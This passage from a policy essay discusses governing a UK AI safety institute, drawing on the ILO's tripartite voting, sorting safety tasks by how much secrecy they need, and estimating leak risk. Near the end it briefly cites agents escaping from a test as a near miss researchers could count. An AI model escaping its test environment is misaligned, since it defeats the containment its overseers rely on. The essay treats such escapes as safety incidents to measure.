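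An AI board of twelve could copy these proportions, with six officials, three company representatives and three union members. A two-thirds majority would take eight votes, so the officials would need support from two of the other six members. The companies could not block a proposal that everyone else supported.

The ILO's weaknesses are well known. Countries choose which conventions to ratify, and the ILO cannot fine them for breaking those conventions. Governments nominate the delegates. They are supposed to agree the choice with the most representative organisations, but an authoritarian government can send delegates from a union it controls. Most of the world's workers do not belong to a union, and consumers and patients have no vote.

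Shared power can also produce deadlock. Since 2012, employers and workers at the ILO have argued over whether one of its conventions protects the right to strike, and in 2023 its governing body referred the question to the International Court of Justice. An AI board that had to act within days would need a way to make decisions despite such a dispute.

Because International Labour Organization (ILO) conferences negotiate public rules, they are a precedent for letting unions vote on AI policy, but not for giving them access to a dangerous model.

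### What needs to be secret in AI safety

Much of the disagreement about secrecy disappears once a forum's work is divided into tasks. The table is one way to do it.

| Task | What needs protection | Who could take part |
|---|---|---|
| Testing whether a model helps people make weapons | Methods and detailed results | Security-cleared specialists, some of them nominated by outside groups |
| Testing an unreleased model for other faults | Trade secrets | Specialists, with union and civil-society members under a duty of confidentiality |
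| Responding to a newly discovered software flaw | The flaw, until engineers fix it | Specialists and whoever runs the affected services, including devolved governments |
| Choosing which dangers to study | Known gaps in national defences | All groups, with a vote |
| Setting acceptable levels of risk | Very little | All groups, with a vote |
| Writing the rules on what to publish | Very little | All groups, with a vote |
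| Checking that the institute followed its rules | Whatever the institute saw | A cleared reviewer who reports to the public |

AISI already publishes the subjects of its chemical and biological research but not the details. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish their risk thresholds. Since companies can publish these thresholds, secrecy need not prevent union members from helping to set them.

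The division is imperfect, because a board choosing between testing for bioweapons and testing for cyberattacks would want to know how close models are to enabling each, and some of that evidence is secret. Specialists could give the board a summary, for example that a model helps a trained biologist but not a beginner, without revealing how. They could also slant the summary, so the cleared reviewer should be able to compare it with the original results.

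Adding a few people to a secret group also raises the risk of a leak less than it may seem. Suppose each person with access has a 0.5% chance of leaking in a given year, independently of the others. A team of 40 then has an 18% chance of at least one leak that year, and adding two outsiders raises it to 19%. An outsider with a strong motive to publish would add more risk, so vetting and the duty of confidentiality matter.

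Devolved ministers are easier to include. The first ministers of Scotland and Wales joined confidential meetings of COBR, the UK government's emergency committee, during the Covid-19 pandemic. If an AI agent attacked hospitals, devolved ministers would have to keep the wards running and would need some of the same information as UK ministers.

### Where the comparison fails

Works councils have a legal right to information, whereas AISI depends on developers' goodwill. A company that disliked a new board member could share less, so AISI might lose some of its access if it widened its board, unless Parliament gave it a right to test models. A security-cleared reviewer would also depend on developers' goodwill, because even unrestricted access to AISI's files would not include what a developer had withheld from AISI.

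The damage from a leak also differs. An employer can often recover from losing a trade secret, and a court can award compensation. Nobody can recall instructions for making a pathogen once they are online, so the threat of prison may not be enough protection, even if it works well enough for works councils. This is a good reason to restrict the first task in the table, but it has little bearing on thresholds or publication rules.

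Even with hundreds of factories to compare, researchers could not agree on what safety committees achieved. They will have much less data from a handful of AI institutes, and a catastrophe caused by AI might happen once or never, whereas factory injuries are common enough to count. Researchers could still count near misses, such as agents that escape from a test.

A reviewer of a frontier AI model would also have to report sooner, while people were still using the model. An annual report on a terrorism law is still useful when it appears because the law may stay in force for decades, but developers can replace a frontier model within months.
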